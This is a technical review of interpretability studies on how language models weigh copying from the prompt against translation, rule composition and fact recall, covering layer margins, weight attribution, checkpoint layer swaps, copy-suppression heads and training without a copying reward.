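When a multilingual model has to translate "dance" into German, the copy "dance" competes with the translation "Tanz". Körner and colleagues investigated which of the 24 layers in their 1.7-billion-parameter model, numbered 0 to 23, favour each candidate. They used the logit lens to compare the candidates and the ExPLAIND method to find the weights responsible. They then altered those weights, and later combined layers from different checkpoints, to see how the answers changed.

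### The translation-over-copy margin

The translation-over-copy margin at layer $L$ is the log probability of the translation minus that of the source word, both read with the logit lens:

$$m_L = \log p_L(w_{\text{translation}}) - \log p_L(w_{\text{source}})$$

A positive margin means the translation is ahead. The change from one layer to the next is

$$\Delta m_{L \to L+1} = m_{L+1} - m_L$$

Körner and colleagues call a step between layers "copy-promoting" if this change is negative and "translation-promoting" if it is positive. The numbers below are invented.

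| Layer | "dance" (copy) | "Tanz" (translation) | Margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −9.0 | −9.2 | −0.2 | |
| 8 | −7.5 | −9.0 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| 9 | −7.3 | −8.6 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| 10 | −7.2 | −8.3 | −1.1 | +0.2 |

The step from layer 7 to layer 8 is copy-promoting even though "Tanz" also becomes more likely, because "dance" gains more.

In the real model, averaged over all 72 translation directions, the copied word gained on the translation most clearly from layer 7 to 8 and from layer 12 to 13, and more weakly between layers 15 and 17. These steps appeared while the model was learning to copy and were still there at the end of training. Across most other layers, the translation gained a little on the copied word, with larger gains near the output. These gains grew during training until together they outweighed the few large losses, so the model learned to translate despite the steps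 that favour copying.

The researchers also tracked the words for the same concept in the other seven languages. Up to about layer 14, the candidates in all nine languages had similar log probabilities. From layer 15, the source word's log probability rose above the rest, and later in training the translation's did too. At the last layer, the source word's log probability dropped noticeably. Early in training, the last layer also lowered the log probability of copies that were correct translations, such as "ala" from Spanish to Italian. Later in training it no longer did, so something near the output seems to have become better at lowering only the incorrect copies.

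Other models also shift to the target language late. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that, in logit-lens readings of two models, the target language became much more common only around the last four layers, though the exact point probably depends on the model and the task.

### How far to trust the margin

The logit lens can be unreliable at middle layers, so *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens instead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that, at most layers of one GPT-Neo model, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits towards some tokens over others. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

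In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This error would invalidate a study of copying that read the lens at the source word. But Körner and colleagues read it at the opening quotation mark where the answer begins, so this error alone can't favour "dance".

Another problem is that the scoring can favour longer words. For a word with several tokens, the researchers supplied the correct tokens one at a time and averaged their log probabilities. Suppose a two-token word scores −6 on its first token and −0.2 on its second, which is very likely once the first is in place. Its average is −3.1, which is higher than the score of a one-token word at −5, although the model would be more likely to start writing the shorter word.

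Averaging over all 72 directions should remove much of this bias, because every language is the source as often as it is the target. If the lens overestimates "Tanz" at some layer, the margin from English to German is too high and the margin from German to English is too low by about the same amount. These errors don't cancel in the curves for individual languages.

A more serious ambiguity remains after averaging, because the margin alone isn't enough to tell whether a step that promotes the source word is copying it or helping to translate it. To translate "dance", the model has to fetch information about "dance" from earlier in the prompt. When that information reaches the final position, the lens may show the source word rising, even if later layers use the information to produce the translation.

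### How ExPLAIND divides up a change in the loss

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, worked out how to divide a change in a model's loss among its weights and its training samples. During training, each update moves every weight slightly, and these movements change the loss on any given test word. For one update, the method works as follows:

1. For each weight, find how steeply the loss on the test word rises or falls as the weight moves. The slope changes along the way, so average it over 100 points between the old weights and the new ones.
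2. Split the weight's movement into the parts that come from each training sample. The optimizer's habit of shrinking all weights a little, called weight decay, gets a part of its own.
3. Multiply the average slope by each part of the movement.

For weight $i$ and training sample $k$, the share is

$$\text{share}_{i,k} = \bar{g}_i \, \Delta\theta_{i,k}$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the average slope and $\Delta\theta_{i,k}$ is the part of the weight's movement that comes from the sample.

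Suppose one sample pushes a weight up by 0.003 and another pushes it down by 0.001. If the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −5, their shares of the change in loss are −0.015 and +0.005. The update lowers the loss by 0.010 through this weight, and all of that improvement comes from the first sample. One can add such shares over a whole layer, or over all the training text in one language.

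The shares should add up to the actual change in loss. Körner and colleagues checked this on 200 word translations at 50 checkpoints, and the sum was off by less than 1% on average. They analysed only one update in every 500 to keep the computation manageable.

With the model's real training data, the layers nearest the input had the most influence on translation during the copying phase. Attention layers and MLPs contributed equally at first, but attention's share grew after about 5 billion tokens. The researchers suggest that this reflects the shift from context copying to source-word copying.

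Eichin and colleagues saw influence move from MLPs to attention in EuroLLM too, but only around step 60,000, or roughly 750 billion tokens at the batch size they describe. They were decomposing the loss on ordinary text, so the two shifts may be largely unrelated.

### Scoring weights for copying

To find the weights involved in the competition, Körner and colleagues built matched pairs of predictions. They took words that the model usually failed to translate between English, French, German and Chinese. Each word appeared twice, once with its translation as the answer and once with the source word. They computed the loss only on the answer tokens.

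They also needed training text that ought to encourage translation. Two of the researchers wrote short English sentences containing the test words, and translation systems translated them into the other languages. The researchers joined the versions end to end to make a small parallel text. They then computed what this text would have contributed to a training update, without ever training the model on it.

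The copy score of a group of weights is its influence on the copied answers minus its influence on the translated ones:

$$D_{\text{copy}} = \Delta\text{loss}_{\text{copy}} - \Delta\text{loss}_{\text{translation}}$$

An answer becomes more likely as its loss falls, so a negative score marks weights through which the text would help copying more than translation. These examples are invented.

| Change in loss on the copy | Change in loss on the translation | Copy score | Label |
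|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 | Copy-promoting |
| −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 | Copy-suppressing |
| +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 | Copy-suppressing |

The label "copy-suppressing" is slightly misleading, because in the middle row the copy also becomes more likely, though by less than the translation. The score also measures what updating these weights would do, which is different from what the weights do when the model answers a prompt.

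Körner and colleagues kept only the weight groups with at least half the influence of the top-ranked one. The strongest copy-promoting weights in the first phase were the value projections ($W_V$) in layers 0 to 2, which help determine what an attention head writes. The strongest copy-suppressing weights in the second phase were six matrices in layers 6 to 9: the MLP output matrices in layers 6 and 7, the key and value projections in layer 8, and the query and key projections in layer 9.

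### Turning the weights up and down

The researchers then doubled or halved each group of weights in saved checkpoints, without any further training.

| Weights | Change | Copying the source word | Copying a solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value projections, layers 0–2 | Doubled | Almost triples in the final model | Almost triples in the final model |
| Value projections, layers 0–2 | Halved | Falls | Little change |
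| Six matrices, layers 6–9 | Doubled | Falls at first, rises from about 20 billion tokens | Rises |
| Six matrices, layers 6–9 | Halved | Falls at first, little change from about 20 billion tokens | Rises |

Layers 0 to 2 clearly favour the copied word. Doubling a value projection in these layers, which doubles what the layer's attention writes, made copying dominate the answers at every checkpoint. Halving it cut the number of exact copies in the final model from 2,203 to 964, while translation accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points.

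Most of that drop came from words whose translation is identical, where copying gives the right answer. These words contribute only about 4 points to the model's score, so even a small drop may mean that the model now gets a good share of them wrong. Halving these weights seems to weaken copying in general, whether or not the copy is correct.

The margin covers only the position where the answer begins, but early layers can also affect copying by changing what is stored at other positions. Induction heads, for instance, rely on labels that a previous-token head writes through its value projection, so weaker labels would mean weaker copying many layers later. This could explain why layers 0 to 2 matter so much even though the margin shows no large copy-promoting step there, but Körner and colleagues didn't examine individual heads. They also scaled only the groups that ExPLAIND had picked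 out, so it is unclear how much copying would change if one doubled other weights in the early layers.

The results for layers 6 to 9 are harder to interpret, because both doubling and halving these weights made the model copy more from the solved examples. If the weights simply suppressed copying, doubling them should have reduced it. Körner and colleagues conclude that the weights mainly control where the model copies from.

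The arithmetic of attention makes this plausible. Doubling both the queries and the keys in layer 9 multiplies every attention score by four, and halving both divides it by four. If one position scores 1 higher than the only alternative, it normally gets 73% of the attention. Doubling would raise that to 98%, and halving would lower it to 56%. Either change could disrupt the choice between the source word and the examples. But any disturbance to well-tuned attention might also push the model back towards the cruder kind of copying it learned first, which would be a more mundane explanation.

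The role of these weights also seems to change during training. In the first half, both doubling and halving them reduced source-word copying. From around 20 billion tokens, doubling them raised copying above its normal level, and halving them had little effect. The researchers suggest that by then the model can translate well enough for these layers to supply the source word as a fallback when no translation is available. This is a guess based on timing, since the model becomes able to translate at about the same point in training as the effect of the weights changes.

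### Combining layers from different checkpoints

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) combined layers from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained further on mathematics in English and the other on general tasks in a language such as Swahili. They replaced the first and last few layers of the mathematics version with those of the language version. Without further training, the resulting model was better at mathematics in that language than either version.

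Körner and colleagues used the same technique to determine when different layers developed. They divided their model into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), a middle block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). The division follows *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), which proposes that models convert the input into a shared form, work on the task, and then convert the result into the output language.

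In the main experiment, the final model's bottom and top blocks replace those of each earlier checkpoint, which keeps its own middle block. If the hybrid translates well, that middle block must already do its part of the translation.

| Training of the middle block | Result |
|---|---|
| From 10 billion tokens | Up to about 10 percentage points better than the unaltered checkpoint |
| 18.8 billion tokens | 90% of the final model's accuracy |
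| 25 billion tokens | 98% of the final model's accuracy |

The final model translates 32.1% of the words correctly, and 90% of that is about 29%. A middle block from halfway through training was therefore almost as useful as the finished one, even though the complete model at that point did noticeably worse. Körner and colleagues infer that the mechanism for translating words without shared tokens largely exists before its effect is visible in the model's answers.

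Two other kinds of evidence agree with this. Baherwani and colleagues got a model to copy one checkpoint earlier than it otherwise would by supplying only the later attention patterns. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues gave EuroLLM a word's average state from other languages. Even early checkpoints usually produced the right word at least as often as they did when translating normally, so the model could evidently use the shared representation while it still tended to copy.

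The other combinations suggest that the bottom block was holding the earlier checkpoints back. Every hybrid with the final bottom block translated somewhat better than the original checkpoint, while adding only the final middle block didn't help. Combining the final bottom and middle blocks with an early top block worked about as well as the main experiment during the first half of training, and slightly worse after that. The middle layers were useful early, but they probably needed better input from the layers below.

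The percentages make the dates look more certain than they are. Bandarkar and colleagues expected problems if their two versions had trained further apart, because the layers of one might no longer be able to use the other's vectors. Körner and colleagues combined blocks up to tens of billions of tokens apart in training. When a hybrid with a middle block from early in training fails, that block may have learned nothing useful yet, or its output may be in a form that the top block from the end of training can't use. The swaps can therefore show that the middle block was ready by a certain point, but not that it wasn't ready earlier.

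The opposite error is also possible in principle. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined parts of image-recognition networks and sometimes got high accuracy from layers that should not have fitted together. They suspected that the connecting layer they had trained had learned to solve the task itself. Körner and colleagues trained no connecting layer, so this is less likely to have happened in their hybrids.

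Eichin and colleagues had earlier trained a much simpler network, a small transformer, to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It memorized its training examples long before it could solve new ones. Putting its fully trained embedding and output layers into earlier checkpoints improved the predictions, while other combinations made them worse. In that network too, the inner layers were useful before the outer ones had adapted to them.

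### Which layers hold copying down?

The same hybrids show that the middle block helps keep the model from copying when it should translate. The unaltered model copied most often around the boundary between the two phases. Using the final bottom and top blocks raised this peak. Using the final bottom and middle blocks removed it, even though the top block came from a checkpoint that copied a great deal.

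A fully trained bottom block is therefore not enough to limit copying, and a fully trained top block doesn't make up for an undertrained middle block. The bottom and middle blocks have to work together. One simple explanation is that they supply a strong enough signal for the translation to outscore the copied word, in which case nothing needs to suppress the copy directly.

Logit lens results give some reason to think that the model also penalizes translations for resembling the source word, even when they are correct. In the second phase, the upper layers increasingly lowered correct translations that shared tokens with the source word, and the last two layers then raised them again. Correct translations without shared tokens showed no such dip. If the translation were only getting stronger, there would be no reason for shared tokens to count against it.

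Körner and colleagues attribute this penalty to the bottom and middle blocks because the upper layers act on the output of those blocks. The readings alone don't establish this, since training also changed the upper layers' own weights. The swaps are better evidence, but they show only that the bottom and middle blocks are sufficient to remove the peak.

### Are there copy-suppression heads in layers 6 to 9?

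Despite the name "copy-suppressing parameters", these experiments do not show that layers 6 to 9 contain heads like head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which attends to a token the model is about to copy and lowers that token's logit.

Two of the six matrices belong to MLPs, which can't attend to earlier tokens. The other four each serve every head in their layer, so scaling one changes 16 heads at once. Late in training, doubling the six matrices increased source-word copying, although stronger suppression heads should reduce it. The matrices are also in layers 6 to 9, in the first half of this model, whereas suppression head 10.7 is in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small.

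ExPLAIND can't fill the gap because, as Eichin and colleagues acknowledge, its scores are not causal. The scores do partly predict the effects of interventions. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring weights of a small image classifier, it kept its accuracy about as well as with an established pruning method that retrains the network after each round of deletions. The scores were worse at predicting the effect of removing training samples. In the translation model, the causal evidence comes from the scaling tests and swaps, which act on whole matrices and blocks.

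Finding individual heads would take head-by-head tests like those that Lasnier and colleagues ran on finished models. To identify copy suppression, researchers would also have to show that a head's attention to "dance" depends on the model already predicting "dance". The last layer, where the source word's log probability drops, looks like a more promising place to start than layers 6 to 9. Körner and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so others could trace any head they find there back to when it formed.

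## What happens when the prompt offers a wrong answer to copy?

When a model copies a wrong answer in translation, it tends to copy the source word. A prompt can also mislead a model with an example that closely resembles the question, and the model then has to build the right answer from rules in the prompt. If the prompt contains a false statement instead, the model has to recall a fact from training to avoid copying it.

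### The made-up-word test

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested models on small invented languages in which endings carry meanings. One prompt contains these lines:

| Meaning | Word |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
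| big many wug | ? |

The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", because "big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak". No example in the prompt combines "big" and "many". The closest is "big one zud", and copying its endings gives the incorrect "wug-or-um". The words, the endings and the missing combination change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't have memorized the answer.

Once the model has written "wug-or-", an induction head would promote the wrong answer, "um", because that follows the only earlier "or-" in the prompt. To check that such heads contribute to the error, Yang and colleagues took the 16 heads in Pythia-2.8B with the highest induction scores and replaced their outputs with outputs from other prompts. Given the correct start of the word, the model then chose the right next ending 49% of the time, up from 18%.

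The main measure compares the probabilities of the copied form and the form that follows the rules:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copy}}}{p_{\text{copy}} + p_{\text{rule}}}$$

If the model gives "wug-or-um" a probability of 6% and "wug-or-nak" 2%, the copy probability is 75%. It would also be 75% with probabilities of 0.006% and 0.002%, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either form. The researchers therefore also recorded how often the right form ranked first among the four possible combinations of endings, where guessing would give 25%. They also recorded how often the model wrote the right form without being given any candidates.

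### Which models copy?

Six of the 17 models had a copy probability of at least 70%, eight were at 30% or below, and three were in between. The table shows some of these 17 models.

| Model | Copy probability | Right form ranks first | Model writes the right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
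| Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Under 1% | 100% | 93% |

Size alone doesn't explain which models copy, since Pythia-12B copies and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B mostly applies the rules. Within each of the two Qwen families, though, copying falls steadily as the models get larger, so size probably matters among models with similar training.

The amount of training may matter too. The Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B was still copying at that point in its training. But more training isn't always enough. OLMoE, another model from the Allen Institute, still tended to copy after 5 trillion tokens.

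To find out which part of the prompt determines the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to selected words. Pythia-2.8B normally makes the copied form about 8 times as likely as the right one. Blocking attention to the "um" endings in the closest examples made the right form about 13 times as likely as the copy. Qwen3-8B normally makes the right form far more likely, but when attention to the word "many" in the question was blocked, the copy became about 4.5 times as likely as the right form.

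The Pythia models do use the question to choose among combinations in the prompt, but they can rarely build a new one. In another test, the researchers asked for a combination in the prompt, such as "big one", and replaced the internal state at "one" with the state from a prompt that asked for "many". When the new target also appeared in the prompt, the Pythia models wrote it 59% to 69% of the time. When it was the combination missing from the prompt, they wrote it at most 8% of the time, compared with 91% for Qwen3-8B.

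### Control, preference and generation

Checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B show how a model gets from copying to applying the rules. Let $m$ be the natural logarithm of $p_{\text{rule}}/p_{\text{copy}}$. Yang and colleagues measured how much $m$ changes when they block the closest example's ending, and how much it changes when they block the requested value ("many"):

$$D = |\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}| - |\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|$$

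When $D$ turns negative, the requested value has more control over the answer than the example does.

| Training tokens | What changed in OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | The model starts its answer with the new word |
| 76 billion | It usually gives the right ending for "big" or "small" alone |
| 224 billion | It writes combinations shown in the prompt half the time |
| 336–630 billion | The requested value gains control |
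| 338 billion | It usually gives the right ending for "one" or "many" alone |
| About 1.5 trillion | The missing form ranks first more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | The model writes the missing form 15% of the time |

A model can therefore change how it uses the prompt long before its answers improve. By 630 billion tokens, the copied form and the correct form had similar probabilities, but the correct form ranked first on fewer than 25% of prompts. The model must often have ranked one of the other two combinations first, which the copy probability does not include. "Wug-il-nak" is a plausible candidate because it reuses the endings of "small many vok".

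The later dates depend on the chosen threshold, and repeating the test with new prompts gave an accuracy date of 1.8 trillion tokens. Writing the correct form is also harder than ranking it. Even at the end of training, OLMo-2-7B wrote the correct form on only 30% of prompts. It wrote the copied form on 4% and stopped after one ending on 63%, so copying was no longer the main reason for its failures.

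The order was similar in most other training runs that got above chance. Of the 17 runs the researchers followed, seven ended above chance, and in all seven the requested value had gained control, at least briefly, by the time accuracy passed chance. None of the other ten showed a lasting change. The main exception to this order is an older OLMo model, in which control went back and forth until 2.3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had passed chance at about 1.6 trillion.

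The order also depends on the form of the task. When short codes replaced the word endings, OLMo-2-7B passed chance at about 143 billion training tokens, and the requested value first controlled its answer at 168 billion. These points are too close to tell which came first. The model began writing the missing form at about 131 billion, so not every task that requires combining two rules shows the long delays in the table.

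### Is it enough to stop the copying?

If a model has the right answer but scores the copied one higher, weakening its copying heads should reveal the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model from Hugging Face. They trained it further on a billion tokens of ordinary text, penalising ten copy-favouring heads for attending from the answer position to the end of the closest example.

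In other runs, the researchers used no penalty but replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents. These defined endings for an invented language and included questions about combining them, with answers. Some documents had a question that required a combination not shown earlier in the document, while in others the questions required only combinations already shown on a different word. The researchers ran each version twice.

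| Continued training | Copy probability | Model writes the right form |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on copying heads | 56%, 57% | 0%, 0% |
| Documents with a missing combination | 27%, 13% | 71%, 84% |
| Documents with every combination shown | 27%, 19% | 65%, 77% |

The penalty reduced the ten heads' attention to the ending from over 30% to under 1%. The copied form and the correct form became almost equally likely, but the model never wrote the correct one.

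Suppressing a copy produces the right answer only if that answer is already a strong candidate, as "war" is after "All's fair in love and". A model that hasn't learned to combine "-or" and "-nak" has no such candidate.

However, the penalty didn't stop all copying. The closest ending still affected the answer more than the requested value did, so other heads were evidently still using that ending. In Pythia-2.8B, weakening copying by replacing the induction heads' outputs raised the share of prompts on which the model wrote the missing form from 5% to 11%. Weakening copying can therefore help a little if the model has some ability to build the form. Both experiments began with models that had already learned to copy, so they don't show the effect of discouraging copying throughout training.

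The synthetic documents worked quickly. A larger SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote the right form on 56% of prompts after only 50 million tokens of training, about 1.5 million of them from those documents. After a billion tokens it reached 99%, compared with about 1% for a model trained on ordinary text alone. Real passages that defined a term and later used it made no difference, so training on definitions wasn't enough by itself.

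The documents that showed every combination worked almost as well, which is surprising because a model could answer all their questions by copying. One explanation is that the model still has to use both requested values to find the right example to copy. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on similar prompts, its copy probability was still 83% after 250 steps, and the closest example had far more influence than before. By step 1,000, the right form ranked first on at least 70% of prompts. Here too, copying grew stronger for a time before the model learned to combine the endings.

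The models' training did not carry over well to other tasks. The researchers trained small add-on weights for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models then wrote the missing form on 91% to 100% of prompts. On two outside tests of combining rules, only one version of Llama 3.1 improved, gaining 12 percentage points on one test but losing 7 on the other. OLMo-2-7B lost 17 to 22 points on SCAN, which asks for the sequence of actions that a command describes.

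Yang and colleagues had a language model turn real documents into exercises that defined a label or rule and then asked a question about it. After training on these, SmolLM2-1.7B was about 17 points more accurate at sorting questions and encyclopedia entries into categories with made-up names, but its performance on the made-up-word test didn't change.

### A false statement against a stored fact

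A model that has to recall a fact can't build the answer from the prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Competition of Mechanisms*, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying gives "Google", while the stored fact is "Apple". Whether "Google" is an error is debatable, since the word "Redefine" invites it, so the test is best seen as measuring whether the model uses the prompt or its stored knowledge.

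The false answer was more probable than the true one on 96% of prompts in GPT-2 small and about 70% in Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-2 small, the heads that determined which answer was more probable were mostly the same ones that determine the model's answer in the indirect-object task. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly promoted the false answer. The first three are the main name movers, and 10.10 is one of their backups.

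The negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false answer. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit by about 1.1, but they did not raise the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.1% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share rose to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share of factual answers from 30% to 50%.

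Ortu and colleagues described this as strengthening factual recall. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (*Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, 2025) tested that description by putting the true statement in the prompt, so that copying and recall both gave "Apple". When they multiplied the heads' attention by ten, the share of correct answers fell below 70% in both models, and Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead. Boosting the heads should not have reduced accuracy if they opposed only false answers. The heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true, as McDougall and colleagues' account of head 10.7 predicts.

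Some of the apparent recall was probably copying too. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name already contained the correct answer, as "Honda Aviator" contains the name of its maker. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the correct answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the other prompts. On 45% of the other prompts, it gave neither the correct answer nor the false one. When the false answer was suppressed, GPT-2 may often have copied the correct one from the subject's name instead.

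*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports another problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that GPT-2 had learned, but without the false statement, the model ranked the right answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again and still reproduced the main results.

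They also found that rewording the prompt could have as large an effect as changing the heads. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time without changes to its heads, compared with 5% for the original wording. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but the gap in results is large enough that much of the model's original tendency to answer "Google" probably came from repeating the sentence.

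The method worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B. Boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, or disabling the one that most favoured the false answer, raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. Either the larger model spreads this work over more heads, or the logit lens failed to find the important ones.

### Do heads always take the same side?

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the relevant heads into "memory heads" and "context heads" and pruned one group to make the model favour either its memory or the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads don't have such a fixed role. In Gemma-2b, removing head 9.3 made the false answer 13 percentage points more likely when the prompt stated it in one sentence, but 17 points less likely when a coherent paragraph supported it. Two of the four heads with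 the largest effects on the short prompts reversed in this way.

The effects of removing several heads don't add up. With a misleading paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the true answer was 3%. Removing the three heads whose individual removal helped most raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%, even though removing each one alone had helped. Removing a head changes the input to later heads, as in self-repair, so the effect of removing one head is a poor guide to the effect of removing several.

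A head's role may be more stable when the type of conflict stays the same. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested models on images that contradicted their stored knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. Of the 20 heads that most favoured the image, 13 in one model and 14 in another were the same on two separate datasets.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed the model's state at chosen words instead of removing heads. They averaged the difference between its states when the false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence and when it appeared in a relevant one, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference during a new prompt. Subtracting 3 times the difference was enough to induce copying, and it worked at several positions. Restoring recall required adding 30 times the difference, which made the text less fluent and worked only at the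 false answer itself. This fits the idea that recall is harder to produce than copying, but the instructions also told the models to copy the answer if the text contained one, which favored copying.

### Memory and copying in other models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on six kinds of fact and found that larger models rely more on memory overall. But how much a model relies on memory can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. For Qwen3-14B, changing how the prompt asked for a country's capital shifted the share of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points. Training the base models further had inconsistent effects. On capitals, it raised the memorized share by 41 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 but lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3.

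Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without a false statement in the prompt, to see which facts they knew. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. When these models repeat a false author from the prompt, copying isn't overriding a fact they knew, and copy suppression could not produce the right name. Capitals are a fairer test, since most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew them.

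Attention may make a model more likely to repeat falsehoods. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared Pythia with Mamba, a type of model that processes text without attention. With 31 lines of text in the prompt, every attention model with at least 410 million parameters repeated a planted falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. The Mamba models kept their own answer 20% to 68% of the time, and Pythia at most 4.2%. The models' own answers weren't necessarily right, but even when attention models had learned the true fact, they repeated the falsehood at least 93.5% of the time.

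Results on the made-up-word test mostly followed a steady order during training, but nobody has shown the same for whether models follow memory or the prompt. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used examples with reversed labels, such as happy reviews labelled "negative", and found that models frequently switched between the usual labels and the prompt's labels as training went on. A single checkpoint could therefore be misleading about which source a model relies on. On film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while large ones often followed the prompt.

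## What happens to other abilities when copying is weakened?

In most of the training runs described so far, models learned to copy before they learned to translate or combine rules. Copying could help models learn these later abilities, but the order would be the same if it competed with them or was unrelated to them. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to weaken copying and see how the other abilities change. Şahin and colleagues did this during training, and several other groups have done it after training.

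### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens of ordinary text, but the loss ignored every token that an induction head could have supplied. They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method skips a token if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the passage. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the set of skipped positions is

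$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In the sentence below, bold type marks the skipped tokens, treating each word as one token.

> Under the bridge the grey heron slept, and at noon the **grey heron** woke.

The second "grey" and the second "heron" are skipped because each follows the same word as before. The last "the" is also a repeated word, but it counts because it follows "noon" for the first time. "Woke" counts too, and an induction head would wrongly predict "slept" there. The model still reads the skipped tokens and can use them to predict later ones, but it isn't rewarded for predicting them correctly.

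The rule skipped 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7% of the text. This share somewhat overstates how often simple copying would succeed, because any earlier match is enough for the rule to skip a token. In the example, both "bridge" and "grey" had already followed "the", so an induction head would have had to choose between them. The share also leaves out near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space. In a stricter version of the method, the researchers also skipped pairs that resembled an earlier pair by a deliberately loose criterion, which raised the share to 52.5%.

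Hapax removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against it, because at every position that still counts toward the loss, repeating the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token would be a mistake.

### How much copying remained?

Skipping nearly a third of the tokens also gives the model less to learn from, which could weaken any ability. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained another model that skipped the same number of tokens at random positions. After 5,000 training steps, they tested how well each model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens. The normal model was right 93.7% of the time, the model with random skipping 93.5%, and the Hapax model 13.3%. The Hapax model's low accuracy therefore came from which tokens it skipped, not how many. It later recovered some of its copying ability, and by the end of training it was about a third as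 accurate as the normal model.

Hapax training also changed the attention heads. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point, after a sudden rise early in training. Only one head in the Hapax model did, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. Among the ten heads with the highest matching scores in each model, six in the Hapax model lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, compared with two in the normal model. This fits the theory that suppressing heads form to correct naive copying, since Hapax makes copying a mistake at every position that counts toward the loss. But these measurements don't show whether the heads respond to a prediction, as strict copy suppression requires.

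Some heads still match repeated tokens, partly because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. These heads label each token with the one before it, and later heads can pick up the labels almost by accident. Inserting the output of a trained layer with a previous-token head into a model with random weights raised the highest matching score among the later, untrained heads from 0.076 to 0.122.

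More direct ways of preventing copying had failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to get the copied information from a neighbouring position instead. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of every head with a matching score above 0.3, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Copying is so useful for predicting ordinary text that models learn another way to do it unless training stops rewarding it.

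### Other abilities developed anyway

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. In a second version of the test, they chose examples whose answers all differed from the correct answer to the test question. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Tasks | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
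| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering questions about text (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

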